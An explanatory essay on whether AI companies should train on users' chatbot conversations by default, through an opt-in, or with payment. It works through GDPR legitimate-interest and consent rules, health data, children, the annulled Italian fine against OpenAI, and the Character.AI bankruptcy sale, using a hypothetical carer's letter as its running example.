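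A short formula gives the size of the error. Let p be the share of users who take part, a the proportion of some kind of request among them, and b its proportion among everyone else. The pool then misstates the true proportion by

(1 − p) × (a − b).

Suppose, with invented numbers, that letters about sick relatives make up 1 per cent of requests among people who opt in and 3 per cent among the rest. If 5 per cent of users opt in, such letters make up 2.9 per cent of all requests but only 1 per cent of the training pool, about a third of their true share. Collecting more conversations from the same volunteers would not help, because the error does not depend on the number of conversations. It shrinks as the share of users included rises. If 80 per cent of users stay in under an opt-out system, the error is only a fifth of the difference between the two groups.

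The argument is sound but incomplete, because an opt-out pool is skewed too. People who leave probably care more about privacy or have more sensitive things to discuss, and Ruth left after writing about her brother's illness. A company could also correct an opt-in pool by giving rare kinds of request more weight, as pollsters do with under-represented groups, or by paying carers to contribute. To reweight, though, the company must know how common each kind of request is among people who did not volunteer, and reweighting cannot recover kinds that nobody shared. A test meant to predict user satisfaction needs a representative sample, whereas training on example answers mainly needs enough good examples of each kind. Neither Anthropic's announcement nor OpenAI's privacy page gives figures on how people who agree differ from people who refuse, so the size of the skew is unknown.

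#### The right to leave

Supporters also point out that nobody has to take part. Anthropic tells users that they are "always in control" of the setting, and promises not to use a deleted conversation in future training. OpenAI's *Clear privacy choices, with protections built in* also leaves the choice to users, and promises never to sell conversations and to remove personal identifiers from training sets "wherever possible". On this view, people who mind can opt out and keep using the service, and people who do not mind are spared a question. The argument depends largely on how easily users can find the setting and how much it covers.

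### The legitimate-interest test

In Europe, companies make this argument by claiming legitimate interests, a legal basis separate from consent. When a company relies on it, Ruth does not legally consent to training by leaving her training setting on. The setting is a safeguard, and the company must justify the training whether or not she noticed it.

Two documents explain how regulators judge such claims. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the EU's national regulators, adopted *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* in December 2024 at the request of Ireland's regulator. The opinion sets out general considerations and leaves judgments about particular companies to national authorities. France's regulator, the CNIL, published guidance on 19 June 2025, according to the law blog Inside Privacy. The English version, *Relying on the legal basis of legitimate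 interests*, appeared in January 2026.

The EDPB notes that the GDPR does not rank its legal bases, so consent does not take priority over legitimate interests. The CNIL expects AI developers to rely on legitimate interests most often, partly because consent is hard to obtain at scale or when a company collects data indirectly. That reason applies better to text taken from the web than to chatbot conversations. A company that scrapes a forum may have no way to reach the people who wrote there, whereas Anthropic reached its existing users with a pop-up.

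A company must meet three conditions. It must pursue a legitimate interest, its use of personal data must be necessary for that interest, and the interests and rights of the people concerned must not outweigh the company's interest.

#### A lawful interest

An interest is legitimate if it is lawful, clearly stated, and real rather than speculative. The EDPB's examples include developing a conversational agent to assist users, and the CNIL's include improving a product or service to increase its performance. The interest can be commercial. OpenAI could easily meet this test for Ruth's conversation, because it wants ChatGPT to write better letters and a thumbs-down shows where ChatGPT failed.

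The CNIL gives a precisely defined interest more weight in the balancing test, and considers one as broad as "providing new services to its users" less likely to prevail. OpenAI would therefore have a stronger case if it said that it trains on rejected drafts to improve the tone of personal letters than if it relied on "improve model performance".

#### Necessity

The company must next show that using personal data will serve its purpose and that no less intrusive method would achieve it. The EDPB adds that the amount of data must be proportionate. It considers using personal data unnecessary if the company could achieve its purpose with a model that involves none.

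Critics reply that a company could use paid writers, volunteers or synthetic text (text that a model generates). Whether this objection succeeds depends on how good the alternative has to be, and the EDPB's opinion includes two standards. In the main text, the EDPB asks regulators to consider alternatives that would work "just as effectively". A footnote quotes Advocate General Poiares Maduro, an adviser to the EU's Court of Justice, who thought it enough for an alternative to "perform adequately", even if the existing system was more effective or convenient. The CNIL's advice is closer to the main text, since it recommends synthetic data where this does not harm the model's performance.

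The stricter reading would be awkward for the companies, because Claude was already a working commercial product under Anthropic's 2024 terms, which by default kept consumer conversations out of training. Anthropic can answer that it changed the terms because it expected better models, and that methods adequate in 2024 may not produce the models it wants now. If an alternative to using conversations must be equally effective, this answer is reasonable, though Anthropic would need evidence for it. The EDPB also quotes a second adviser, Advocate General Rantos, who wrote in a case about Meta that the data use must be more than merely useful to the company.

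The skewed-sample argument could provide some of that evidence by showing that volunteers cannot replace the full range of users. The EDPB accepts that a company may use personal data to avoid bias and error, but only if it states that aim clearly and specifically and cannot achieve it with other data, including synthetic or anonymised data. OpenAI would have a stronger case if it explained which users or tasks an opt-in pool would miss.

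Even if OpenAI needs requests like Ruth's, it may not need hers in full. A model could learn how to write to a head teacher about caring for a relative from a version that changes the teacher's subject and the brother's illness. The EDPB suggests the milder step of replacing real names and email addresses with fake ones, which it thinks particularly suitable for training language models because the actual details often do not matter. OpenAI's filter removes names but would leave the teaching post and the disease, so the detail it keeps is its weakest point on the necessity test.

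#### Balancing and reasonable expectations

The company then weighs its interest against the interests of the people concerned. It can count benefits to others as well as its own profit. The CNIL gives the example of a speech-recognition system that helps people with disabilities fill in forms. The benefits of a chatbot that helps carers write to employers could be counted in the same way, and Ruth might benefit herself.

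The sensitivity of the data, the number of people affected, and the severity and likelihood of any harm weigh on the other side. A model is very unlikely to reproduce Ruth's letter, but the consequences could be serious if it did, because the letter reveals Martin's illness and Ruth's genetic risk. The companies' safeguards mostly reduce the likelihood of harm. For example, OpenAI says it trains its models to refuse requests for private details.

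Regulators also ask what Ruth could reasonably have expected when she typed. Some facts favour OpenAI. She dealt with the company directly, knew she was using AI, and had a setting that mentioned improving the model. But the EDPB warns that mentioning a use in a privacy policy does not by itself mean people can reasonably expect it. The EDPB also considers whether the use affects only the service one person receives or changes the service for all customers. Ruth would expect ChatGPT to use Martin's diagnosis in the next draft, but it is less clear that she would expect the diagnosis to shape replies to strangers.

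Two of the CNIL's examples are close to her situation, but it reaches opposite conclusions about them. In one, a shop has a camera system that spots mistakes at self-service tills and wants to reuse the system's data to improve it. The CNIL would generally accept this, as the shop keeps the data in a form that limits identification, informs customers and lets them object easily. In the other, an online coaching platform wants to train a chatbot on clients' exchanges with their advisers. The CNIL requires consent here because clients expect confidentiality and may share sensitive information.

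OpenAI can point out that the coaching case differs from Ruth's because she wrote to software, not a person. But the CNIL's concern about sensitive information applies just as strongly to her, and people often use chatbots as they would an adviser. The till is a better comparison for someone asking ChatGPT how to boil an egg, but coaching is closer to Ruth's letter.

In a 2023 case about Meta, quoted by the EDPB, the Court of Justice did not rule out "product improvement" as a legitimate interest. But it doubted, especially where the user was a child, that this aim could outweigh users' rights, given the scale of Meta's data use, its effect on users and their inability to reasonably expect it.

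#### The right to object and the opt-out

When a company relies on legitimate interests to use people's data, Article 21 of the GDPR lets them object on grounds relating to their particular situation. The company must then stop unless it has compelling reasons that override theirs. An opt-out setting is more generous because the user gives no reason and the company cannot refuse. The EDPB therefore counts an unconditional opt-out, offered before the use begins, as an extra safeguard that can help the company's interests outweigh the user's. Measures the law already requires do not count as extra safeguards. The CNIL recommends a simple checkbox that is easy to find, and says people who object must be able to keep using the service as before.

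OpenAI's setting meets much of this description, but it has two weaknesses. Its feedback rule makes the opt-out conditional, and Ruth's opt-out came too late to cover the letter. The EDPB suggests leaving a reasonable period between collecting data and training on it so that people can use their rights. A two-month wait would have protected her if OpenAI had also applied her opt-out to conversations still waiting to be used for training.

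Ruth can also object to the use of the old conversation under Article 21 and explain that in a town with one secondary school, people could recognise her family. OpenAI would struggle to show a compelling need for that letter. The opt-out setting is easier to use than this formal right, but it protects her less.

### Health data and people outside the conversation

Health data pose the hardest problem for the default. Article 9 of the GDPR forbids their use unless a listed exception applies. The exceptions include explicit consent and data that people have manifestly made public themselves, but not legitimate interest. Passing the three-step test is therefore not enough to allow training on Martin's diagnosis. The CNIL's examples of acceptable chatbot training do not help OpenAI here, because they involve text that people had openly published, and one expressly excludes private conversations.

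Defenders of the default can reply that companies do not seek health data and that people often mention illnesses in passing. If one such mention made a whole pool of conversations unlawful, hardly any company could train on ordinary chats, with or without an opt-out. Defenders can also point out that Anthropic says it uses automated tools to filter or obscure sensitive data, though its announcement does not explain what counts as sensitive. The objection about practicality has some force, but it is a reason to change the law, not an interpretation of it, and the European Commission proposed in November 2025 to confirm legitimate interest as a basis for AI training. Under the present rules, the safest default would exclude conversations that software identifies as being about someone's health unless the user gives permission.

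Martin has no account, so he has no setting to change, and he may never learn that OpenAI holds his diagnosis. He has the same right to object as Ruth, but he cannot use it if he does not know OpenAI has his data. His expectations also count for more than hers on this point, because the EDPB distinguishes people who gave a company their data directly from people whose data it obtained from someone else.

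Supporters reasonably reply that asking users first would not solve the problem either, since Ruth cannot consent for Martin. The balancing test at least requires the company to consider him, whereas relying on Ruth's consent might lead it to forget him. But this argument works only if the company protects him in practice, and the most useful step would be to replace his details before training on them.

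### The Italian fine and its annulment

Only one European regulator has issued a final penalty over ChatGPT's launch, and a court has since annulled it. In March 2023, a fault let some users see the titles of other people's conversations. Italy's regulator, the Garante, banned OpenAI from using the data of people in Italy, then lifted the ban in April in return for a list of changes. According to the Cross-Border Data Forum's *Generative AI and GDPR Enforcement in Europe* (2026), OpenAI introduced its opt-out from training within weeks. The company now cites the opt-out as evidence that users can choose, but adopted it under pressure from a regulator.

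The investigation continued, and on 2 November 2024 the Garante fined OpenAI €15 million and ordered it to run a six-month information campaign on Italian radio, television, newspapers and websites. It found that OpenAI had not reported the March breach to it, had explained its data use poorly, had not checked users' ages, and had not run an earlier campaign. It also found that OpenAI had not shown that it identified a legal basis for training before it began using personal data. This last finding did not settle whether legitimate interests could have covered the training if OpenAI had made the case properly.

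The Rome court annulled the whole decision on 18 March 2026 without considering whether any of these findings was right. Under the GDPR, the regulator in the country where a company has its main or only EU establishment leads cross-border cases. OpenAI had no such establishment when ChatGPT launched, so each national regulator could act. Ireland's Data Protection Commission formally recognised OpenAI's Irish subsidiary on 15 February 2024, three weeks after the Garante opened its formal case.

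The Garante argued that it could still punish violations completed before that date. The judge, Damiana Colla, disagreed. She relied on a 2019 opinion in which the EDPB said that pending cases move to the new lead authority unless a regulator has already made a final decision. The Garante had not made one by February 2024, so she held that it should have sent the file to Dublin, as other regulators had. She did not rule on OpenAI's nine other grounds of appeal, including its challenge to the finding on legal basis.

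The fine no longer stands, though some articles published in 2026 still cite it as if it did, but OpenAI has not been cleared. PPC Land (2026), a digital marketing news site, reported in June that the Garante could still appeal to Italy's highest court, and there appears to be no public report of an appeal since then.

In *Establish, Then Escape?* (2026), the law professor Theodore Christakis and the lawyer Giulio Monga argue that the judge took the case away from Italy without establishing that Ireland could punish conduct that ended before February 2024, so possibly nobody can. As PPC Land summarises their argument, another foreign company could launch across Europe, open a subsidiary once investigations begin, and have every unfinished case moved to one regulator. The gap concerns OpenAI's past conduct. Ireland's regulator can examine how the company uses conversations now, but it appears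 not to have published a decision on the question.

Ireland's Data Protection Commission has preferred negotiation. In 2024, it persuaded Meta to pause training on Europeans' public posts. Meta resumed the following year with clearer notices, an easier way to object and more de-identification. In September 2026, the Commission published *Responsible Artificial Intelligence Innovation*, a review of its supervision of AI from 2021 to 2025 with chapters on legal basis and the right to object.

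In a statement on AI agents on 4 December 2026, the Irish regulator said that several companies, which it did not name, had planned to train on data that AI agents extracted from private message services, and had now committed not to. If Ruth had let one of these companies' agents read her messages to arrange the clinic visits, the data would have included Martin's own words, and the commitment would have kept them out of training without Ruth or Martin having to opt out.

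## The case for asking users first

An opt-out protects people who know about it and act in time. Ruth acted a month late, and Martin could not act at all. Some privacy advocates conclude that a company should have to ask before it trains on anyone's conversations, and should treat no answer as a refusal. noyb, a Vienna-based group founded by the lawyer Max Schrems, has demanded this of Meta. King and colleagues at Stanford want lawmakers to require it of all chatbot companies.

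### Training as a second purpose

Ruth described Martin's illness because she needed a letter. Training serves a different purpose, which is to make the product better for everybody. OpenAI, not Ruth, chose that purpose. On this view, she agreed to the first use by typing her request but has not yet agreed to the second.

Supporters add that people confide in chatbots. Christakis (2026), in *You Trust Your Chatbot With Everything. Should You?*, gives the example of a user who describes three weeks of headaches and nausea, then says he has hidden them from his wife and cannot afford a specialist until next month. Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy & Technology, quoted in Axios' *What happens to the secrets you share with AI* (2026), expects people to confide more, because a system that knows more about them can more naturally ask for further private details.

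noyb explains with an analogy why legitimate interests should not cover this. A thief will never consent to a bank's security cameras, so the bank needs a legal basis that does not depend on the thief. OpenAI is in a different position, because it has Ruth in front of a screen and can simply ask her. The analogy is a good account of why abuse detection cannot wait for a yes. It is weaker as an argument against training, because the GDPR's necessity test is about whether a company needs the data, and a company may need data that it could also have asked for.

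Privacy International's *Large language models and data protection* (2024) makes a related complaint that companies train models on text scraped from the web without the writers' knowledge or consent. The argument applies only partly to chatbot conversations, because chatbot users today are more likely to have heard of AI training than someone who posted on a forum in 2015.

Schrems told Fortune (2024), during a dispute over X's use of its users' data for AI, that EU law "at a bare minimum" requires companies to ask. Regulators disagree, and so did the one German appeal court to consider a similar case. In May 2025 the Higher Regional Court of Cologne declined to stop Meta from training on Facebook and Instagram posts. According to the law firm Loschelder (2025), it counted in Meta's favour that the posts were public and search engines could already find them, that Meta had announced its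 plans the year before, and that users could object well in advance or make their posts private. Ruth could also have objected in advance, but her letter was never public, so noyb's position is stronger for conversations than for posts. EU governments have since backed a reform that, according to noyb, would remove any need to ask.

### What counts as consent

The GDPR defines consent as a freely given, specific, informed and unambiguous indication of a person's wishes, and requires companies to make withdrawing consent as easy as giving it. An opt-in system would have to meet this standard, but OpenAI's training setting does not have to, because the company relies on legitimate interests rather than consent.

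For consent to be unambiguous, Ruth would have to make a statement or take a clear action. Global Compliance News (2020) notes that a slider the company has already set to "on" is not enough, so her untouched setting would not count. EDPB (2026) also rejects scrolling down a page, but accepts swiping a bar if the company has told the user that the swipe means agreement to a particular use. Ruth's thumbs-down would not count either. Although she clicked it deliberately, she was complaining about a stiff draft, and nobody had asked her about training.

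A German court recently applied the rule to a service with a chatbot. Rijo (2026), in *Snap faces up to 250,000 euros per breach over My AI chats*, reports that on 17 September the Regional Court of Cologne barred Snap, the company behind Snapchat, from using pre-ticked boxes to obtain consent to advertising. It also barred Snap from using what people tell its chatbot, My AI, for advertising without a legal basis. The order concerns advertising, not training, and covers only the practices shown in the screenshots before the court, but the court treated users' chatbot conversations as something the company could not simply reuse for a second purpose.

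Consent is free only if users can refuse without losing anything important. OpenAI does well here because it lets people turn off training and keep their chat history. Google did worse in February 2026, when Christakis examined its settings. Gemini users who wanted to return to ordinary conversations had to leave on a setting called Keep Activity, which generally also let Google use those conversations to improve its models. If Ruth had written her letter in Gemini and wanted to revise it next term, she would have had to accept that use too. Being able to choose another chatbot would not have made her consent free. SCL's *WP29 Updated Guidance on Consent* quotes the European regulators' reason, which is that her freedom would then depend on what other companies happened to offer.

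To give informed consent, Ruth would need to know who would use the conversation and for what, and that she could change her mind. It would help her to know that a contractor might read the letter and might see a summary of her ChatGPT memories above it. She probably wouldn't learn this from a link to a privacy policy. Christakis cites British research in which 76 per cent of chatbot users lacked a basic understanding of the privacy risks.

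Specific consent means a separate yes for each purpose. If a shop uses a single question to ask customers whether it may email them offers and pass their details to its sister companies, it has not obtained valid consent to either. noyb goes further in a complaint about Meta, arguing that "artificial intelligence technology" is a technical means and not a purpose. By that standard, "train our models" would not count as a purpose either. This is hard for a company whose model people use for everything from recipes to contract law, since it cannot list every later use. But it could tell Ruth what it hopes to improve, such as the tone of personal letters.

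The rule on withdrawal would have helped Ruth most. If OpenAI had relied on her consent, it would have had to stop using her month-old letter once she withdrew, though any training it had already done would have remained lawful.

### Health and other sensitive data

A company that relies on consent to train on health data needs explicit consent, meaning an express statement about those data and that use. Ruth typed Martin's diagnosis to get a letter, but that was not an express statement about training. Agreeing to training in general when she opened her account would probably not be enough either, because she could not have known then that she would write about Huntington's disease. OpenAI would have to ask again when the subject came up.

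Before a company could ask for explicit consent to use health data, it would have to notice that a conversation contained some. Stanford's *Study exposes privacy risks of AI chatbot conversations* gives an example from King, in which someone asks a chatbot for low-sugar or heart-friendly recipes and the company's systems classify that person as medically vulnerable, though they never mentioned an illness. Similarly, Ruth never typed her own risk of Huntington's disease, yet the GDPR counts disease risk as health data. If software asked for explicit consent at every such hint, people would soon click without reading. If it asked only when someone named a disease, it would miss a lot of health data.

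In *New study maps the privacy gap in consumer AI*, Christakis proposes avoiding the question for such conversations with a "Sealed Mode", a clearly labelled part of the chatbot for health and wellbeing. The company would not train on these conversations or use them for advertising, would delete them quickly, and would let staff read them only in exceptional cases. Any memory would stay inside the sealed part. This would suit someone who sits down to discuss symptoms, but it would suit Ruth less well because she thought she was writing a letter about work and would have had little reason to open a section on health.

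### People who agreed to nothing

Ruth cannot consent for Martin, though his diagnosis is partly her information because it reveals her own risk. She could agree to the use of that sentence as far as it concerns her, but OpenAI cannot use it without also using Martin's information.

OpenAI might ask Ruth to confirm that anyone she mentions has agreed, as it already asks organisations to do when they share data through its developer dashboard. Some users would check with the people they mention, but many would tick the box without asking. The company has to be able to prove consent, and Ruth's tick would not prove that Martin agreed. Huntington's disease also gradually impairs thinking and judgement, so Martin may reach a point where he cannot give valid consent.

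The GDPR does not apply to purely personal activities, so Ruth may tell a chatbot about her brother Martin, just as she may write about him in a letter to a friend. OpenAI has no such exemption. It can argue that it need not inform Martin, because it does not know who he is. The EDPB's *Guidelines 03/2026 on web scraping in the context of generative AI* (2026), a draft for consultation, allow a similar exception for scraping where telling each person would be impossible or take disproportionate effort. But that exception covers only the duty to inform, so OpenAI would still need a legal ground for using Martin's diagnosis.

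Speech makes this worse because a voice session, unlike a typed message, can record other people in the room. If Ruth had dictated her request in the kitchen, the recording might have included Martin talking to someone else. Google sensibly advises Gemini users to "ask permission before recording" others, but this leaves users responsible for getting consent.

Opponents of opt-in can point again to the Cologne appeal court. It accepted that Meta's data would include sensitive data and information about third parties and minors, but held that this did not tip the balance against the company because Meta had taken effective measures to reduce the intrusion. Loschelder calls the court's sentence on this point incomprehensible. Even if the reasoning holds for public posts, it is hard to extend to a diagnosis in a private letter.

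Supporters of prior consent would be most consistent if they let a user's consent cover only what the user reveals about themselves. Companies would replace details of other people and leave out any conversation that reveals the health of someone else who remains identifiable. OpenAI would then be unable to train on Ruth's letter, even if she were happy to share it. A company that wants to help carers write letters could not use many of its best examples, and would have to ask carers to write new ones about invented relatives.

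### Children

King and colleagues' claim that children cannot legally consent to training on their conversations is too broad for Europe. Article 8 of the GDPR lets young people consent to an online service's use of their data from the age of 16 and lets countries lower that age to 13. Germany kept 16, France chose 15 and Belgium chose 13. Below the national age, a parent must agree, and the company must make reasonable efforts to check that the person agreeing is a parent.

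Suppose a 14-year-old asks ChatGPT for help with a chemistry essay and adds that she cannot concentrate because her parents are separating. In Belgium, she could decide for herself whether to let the company train on the conversation. In Germany, one of her parents would have to consent, and a responsible parent might ask to read the conversation first, which she probably wouldn't want. Because asking for parental consent can protect a child from the company but reveal her private conversations to her family, it is better to leave children's conversations out of training than to ask anyone for consent.

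Companies' terms on training with teenagers' conversations differ widely. In May 2025, when King and colleagues collected the terms, Microsoft excluded signed-in minors from training and Google asked teenagers to opt in. Anthropic accepted only adults but did not verify ages when people signed up, so some teenagers were probably using Claude as adults. Amazon, Meta and OpenAI had no separate rule for teenagers, so the researchers infer that these companies probably trained on teenagers' conversations by default. In September 2025, OpenAI added parental controls that let a parent who links accounts with a teenager turn training off, but this is still an opt-out that a parent has to use. Even Google's opt-in may not be valid consent for a 14-year-old in Germany unless a parent has agreed.

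### What a company could ask

A specific request would separate the uses that "Improve the model for everyone" combines. Christakis recommends separate controls for training, product analytics and safety, and wants companies to stop basing how long they keep data on whether users allow training. The questions below apply the same idea to Ruth's conversation. The default answer to each would be no, and she could change any answer later in the same place.

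| Subject | Question to Ruth | If she says no or does not answer |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluation | May we put your requests to new versions of ChatGPT to compare their replies? | OpenAI tests its models on other requests |
| Training | May we train our models on your conversations, which can change the replies other people get? | Her conversations do not affect the models' weights |
| Human review | May our staff and contractors read your conversations to rate the replies? | Only software handles them, apart from safety, legal and support cases |
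| Retention | May we keep the conversations you let us use for two years? | OpenAI deletes its copies after 30 days |

Ruth might well agree to evaluation by software but refuse human review, because a reader who knew the town could recognise her family. At present she cannot express that preference. If she agreed to evaluation but not to longer storage, her request would drop out of the test set after a month, making the set less useful for comparing models over time. A company can fairly explain that to her, but it should not attach five years of storage to a yes about training, as Anthropic does.

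The law may not require companies to ask all four questions. Human review is a method and retention is a length of time, so a company could argue that neither is a separate purpose. The request should still include both, because many people would most want to know about them. It should not include abuse detection, for the reason noyb gives about thieves and cameras.

OpenAI could also ask when Ruth presses thumbs-down, as it already does for developers. It might offer one button to report the stiff draft and another to share the whole conversation so the company can learn from it. Ruth would then know which conversation she was being asked about, which she cannot know when she opens an account.

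### Anthropic's opt-in rule

Claude competed with ChatGPT and Gemini under Anthropic's opt-in rule, which lasted until September 2025. Christakis describes the rule as a significant selling point for people who cared about privacy. A leading company could therefore build and sell a strong model while asking users first.

Anthropic's earlier opt-in rule is weaker evidence of how many people would agree to training. Users opted in mainly by sending feedback, and Anthropic does not seem to have asked all of them a plain question about training, so its change of policy does not show that people refuse when a company asks. Anthropic did ask everyone in its 2025 pop-up, but as Christakis describes it, people who accepted the new terms without switching training off were counted as agreeing. If Anthropic had shown the same pop-up with training switched off by default, it would have learned how many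 people volunteer.

Competition probably explains some of this. The five other companies that King and colleagues studied already trained on conversations by default, so by asking first, Anthropic gave up data that its rivals were collecting. A voluntary promise is hard to keep in those conditions, which is a good reason to prefer a law that binds every company. The companies already know how to run an opt-in system, because they offer one to their business customers.

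### Objections

A common objection is that people are tired of consent requests and click whatever makes them go away. The EDPB's 2020 guidelines on consent acknowledge this "click fatigue" and make companies responsible for solving it. Much of the fatigue comes from cookie banners that cover the page until the reader answers. A request that Ruth can ignore, with silence counted as a no, takes very little of her attention. But a company that wants a yes could keep asking until it gets one, so an opt-in rule would need to limit how often it may ask. The objection applies more strongly to explicit consent for health data, because those requests would have to appear in the middle of conversations.

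Companies also fear that too few people would volunteer. noyb replied to Meta that data from 10 per cent of its users would clearly be enough for a model to learn European languages, and that more people would agree if the company made its conditions clear. Some evidence suggests that a share of this size is realistic. Christakis cites a 2024 Consumer Reports survey of more than 2,000 American adults, in which 45 per cent thought chatbot companies should never store health information, but just under 29 per cent accepted the use of such information for training. However, people who accept training in a survey may not bother to switch it on. noyb's figure also doesn't address the argument that volunteers would be a skewed sample.

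noyb also argues that companies such as OpenAI outperform Meta without any social media posts, so Meta cannot need them. That is a fair point about posts. It does not help the case for opt-in on conversations, because OpenAI was training on its users' conversations by default at the time.

The remaining objection is that asking first is unfair, because people who refuse would still benefit from a chatbot improved with other people's conversations. But the same is true of anyone who opts out today, and of every business whose data the companies exclude by default. People who never give blood can still receive it, and few think that is a reason to take blood without asking. A company could reserve its best model for those who agree, but people who refused would then get a worse one, and consent might no longer be freely given. The objection is stronger if conversations improve models so much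 that a shortage of volunteers would leave everyone with a noticeably worse chatbot.

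## The case that users own their conversations and should be paid

An opt-in system would let Ruth allow or refuse training on her conversations, but it would not let her charge for them. Some economists and technologists think she should be able to, because companies profit from what users type. OpenAI and Anthropic already say that users own their conversations, which sounds as if Ruth could charge for hers.

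### What companies mean by ownership

Under OpenAI's *Terms of Use* (2026), Ruth keeps her "ownership rights in Input" and owns the output, meaning ChatGPT's replies. Claude users similarly keep "any right, title, and interest" they have in what they submit, and Anthropic assigns them its rights, "if any", in the replies.

Both clauses apply only "as between" the user and the company, so they don't change anyone else's rights. The clinic still holds the copyright in the letter Ruth uploaded, and she promised OpenAI that she had all the rights she needed to upload it. The words "if any" matter because a company cannot transfer rights it never had. If the law gives nobody copyright in a reply, Ruth gains none from the assignment.

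Users who own their conversations also give the company a licence, which is permission to use something that still belongs to its owner. A photographer who gives a magazine a free licence to print her picture still owns it, but she cannot charge for that use later. OpenAI's statement that it "may use Content" to improve its services works as a licence, though OpenAI does not call it one. Other companies do use the word. ConductAtlas quotes terms in which users grant the French AI company Mistral a "non-exclusive" licence and the writing tool Grammarly a "royalty-free" one. A user who grants a non-exclusive licence can license the same text to others, and a company with a royalty-free licence owes nothing for using it.

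Who owns a conversation therefore has little bearing on whether a company may train on it. The ownership clause in OpenAI's *Business Terms* is almost identical to the one in Ruth's terms, yet OpenAI may not use business customers' content to improve its services. Anthropic likewise tells schools that they own their outputs and that it may not train on their content. Ruth owns her conversations as much as a business customer does, but she has given OpenAI a wider licence.

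A user's ownership of the chatbot's replies is limited. OpenAI forbids her to use them to develop competing models, but it may use her side of the conversation to develop its own models.

### What the law protects

Copyright protects original wording, and in most countries it begins as soon as Ruth types. It would protect her description of looking after Martin, though probably not a one-line question about boiling an egg. It does not protect facts, so it would not cover Martin's diagnosis or the information that ChatGPT's draft was condescending. Copyright therefore does not protect most of what makes the conversation private or much of what makes it useful to OpenAI.

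The replies have weaker protection. The US Copyright Office requires a human author and says that writing a prompt usually doesn't give a person enough control to count as one. ConductAtlas notes that replies may therefore have no copyright in the United States. If Ruth rewrote half the letter, she would have copyright in her changes. OpenAI also warns that other users may receive similar replies, and its assignment to Ruth does not cover those.

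Neither EU nor American law generally treats personal data as property, but the GDPR gives people rights that resemble parts of ownership. Ruth can ask OpenAI for a copy of her data, ask it to erase the data, and take what she provided to another service. The last right, portability, applies only where a company relies on consent or a contract to use the data, and it must not harm other people's rights. But Ruth cannot sell her data outright, because she could always withdraw her consent after the sale. Martin has the same rights over his diagnosis.

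A bankrupt company may try to sell conversations that its users think of as theirs. Character.AI, a service on which people talk to invented characters, filed for bankruptcy in the United States in October 2026 and put its assets up for sale, including users' conversation histories. State attorneys general argue that the company had promised never to sell that data (Constantin, 2026, *Character.AI ‘promised users they would never sell’ data, AGs say*). The company replies that its privacy policy already allows the transfer (*Character.AI's bankruptcy sale and the handling of user chats*, 2026).

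The company announced in *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026) that Smirks and Pangs Acquisition had won the auction for its app with a bid of more than $32 million in cash and other consideration. Novara Media's *Chatbot Firm Linked to Teen Suicide Wants to Sell Private Chats* (2026) reports that the company withdrew minors' data from the sale after the attorneys general objected. Forty-two of them still oppose the sale, and a court hearing is due on 7 December. If the court approves the sale, the money will go to the company's creditors, and to its owners if anything is left, but not to the users who wrote one side of every conversation.

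The attorneys general do not want users to have a share of the price. *List of States Sounding Alarm on AI Company Selling Kids' Data* (Giella, 2026) quotes Maryland's attorney general, Anthony Brown, as saying that "no Marylanders' privacy, especially our children's, should be for sale". People who think users should be paid believe that companies already trade in conversations and that users should be the ones selling them.

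### Data as labour

The best-known argument for payment comes from five economists and technologists, including Jaron Lanier and Glen Weyl. In *Should We Treat Data as Labor?* (2018), Arrieta-Ibarra, Goff and colleagues object that companies treat data as a kind of capital that they find and collect for free. They argue that this ignores the people who create the data, gives them no reason to produce good data, and concentrates the gains. They propose treating data at least partly as the product of work.

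*Should we treat data as labor?*, their summary of the paper for Brookings, attributes the lack of payment to market power. It describes the large platforms as monopsonists, meaning buyers with so few competitors that they can set the price. A monopsonist keeps the price low by buying less. On this account, paying people for their data would produce more and better data, as well as fairer incomes.

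OpenAI pays Project Lily's reviewers more than $50 an hour to judge whether replies are condescending, and Ruth's thumbs-down gave it the same kind of judgment for free. At $50 an hour, ten seconds of her time would be worth about 14 cents. OpenAI would not pay as much for a click, because reviewers follow detailed instructions and give reasons, but Ruth and the reviewers are doing similar work.

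A company can answer that it has already compensated her with a free chatbot. That fairly describes the bargain for people who use the free version, but it fits subscribers poorly, since Anthropic trains by default on the conversations of people who pay for Claude.

Another objection is that asking for a letter hardly feels like work. In *Radical Markets* (2018), Weyl and the law professor Eric Posner reply by comparing unpaid data work with "women's work", which people also took for granted. But Ruth has not done a day's work in the ordinary sense, as a parent who looks after children has. The comparison is stronger if it rests on bargaining position instead of effort. Like a worker in a town with one big employer, Ruth faces standard terms written by a powerful company that would not notice if she left.

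Lanier and Weyl call their wider goal "data dignity". *Community by Design* (2025) describes it as fair pay, recognition and decent working conditions for the people who supply data. Lanier's version, from his 2013 book *Who Owns the Future?*, would trace whose contributions went into a product and send those people small payments. A data dividend is simpler because it gives the public a share of what companies earn from data without measuring who contributed what. California's governor, Gavin Newsom, proposed one in 2019, but the state has not adopted it.

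### What Ruth's letter might earn

If OpenAI set aside $1 billion a year to pay for conversations and divided it equally among 900 million users, each would receive $1.11. If a typical user has 100 conversations a year, Ruth would earn 1.1 cents for her letter. With a budget of $10 billion, she would earn 11 cents for the letter and $11.11 for the year.

These budgets are invented, but two recent prices suggest that the smaller one is not absurdly low. The News International's *Character.ai sells app and ongoing business for $24.7M cash in bankruptcy auction* (2026) reports a winning bid that included $24.7 million in cash for the platform, its models and 21 million accounts. That is a one-time payment of about $1.18 an account, and the conversations were only part of the purchase. But a bankrupt company facing lawsuits over children's safety is unlikely to get a good price.

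The other price comes from Meta, which offers developers a discount if they let it use their data. Willison (2026) lists the standard price of Meta's Muse Spark 1.2 as $1.25 per million tokens of input and $4.25 per million of output. Developers who agree pay $0.10 and $0.20. If Ruth's conversation had 2,000 tokens of input and 1,000 of output, the discount would be worth about 0.6 cents.

Tunguz, an investor, argues that the gap between the two prices shows what the data are worth. The gap is useful evidence, but it probably overstates the value. Meta may also be cutting prices to win customers from its rivals, and it loses little revenue by giving a discount to developers who would never have paid full price.

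#### Average and marginal value

Dividing a budget by the number of users gives the average value of one user's conversations. OpenAI would lose much less than that if Ruth alone withheld hers, because it would still have billions of others. That smaller loss is the marginal value of her conversations.

Let V(n) be the value to OpenAI of a pool of n conversations. The average value is V(n)/n, and the marginal value is V(n) − V(n−1). Suppose, purely for illustration, that every doubling of the pool adds the same amount of value, so that

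V(n) = k × ln(n).

The average value is then k × ln(n)/n and the marginal value is about k/n, so the average is about ln(n) times the marginal value. With 90 billion conversations a year, ln(n) is about 25. If the whole pool is worth $1 billion, the average conversation is worth 1.1 cents and the marginal one about 0.04 cents. A company that paid everyone only the marginal value would spend about $40 million and keep about $960 million.

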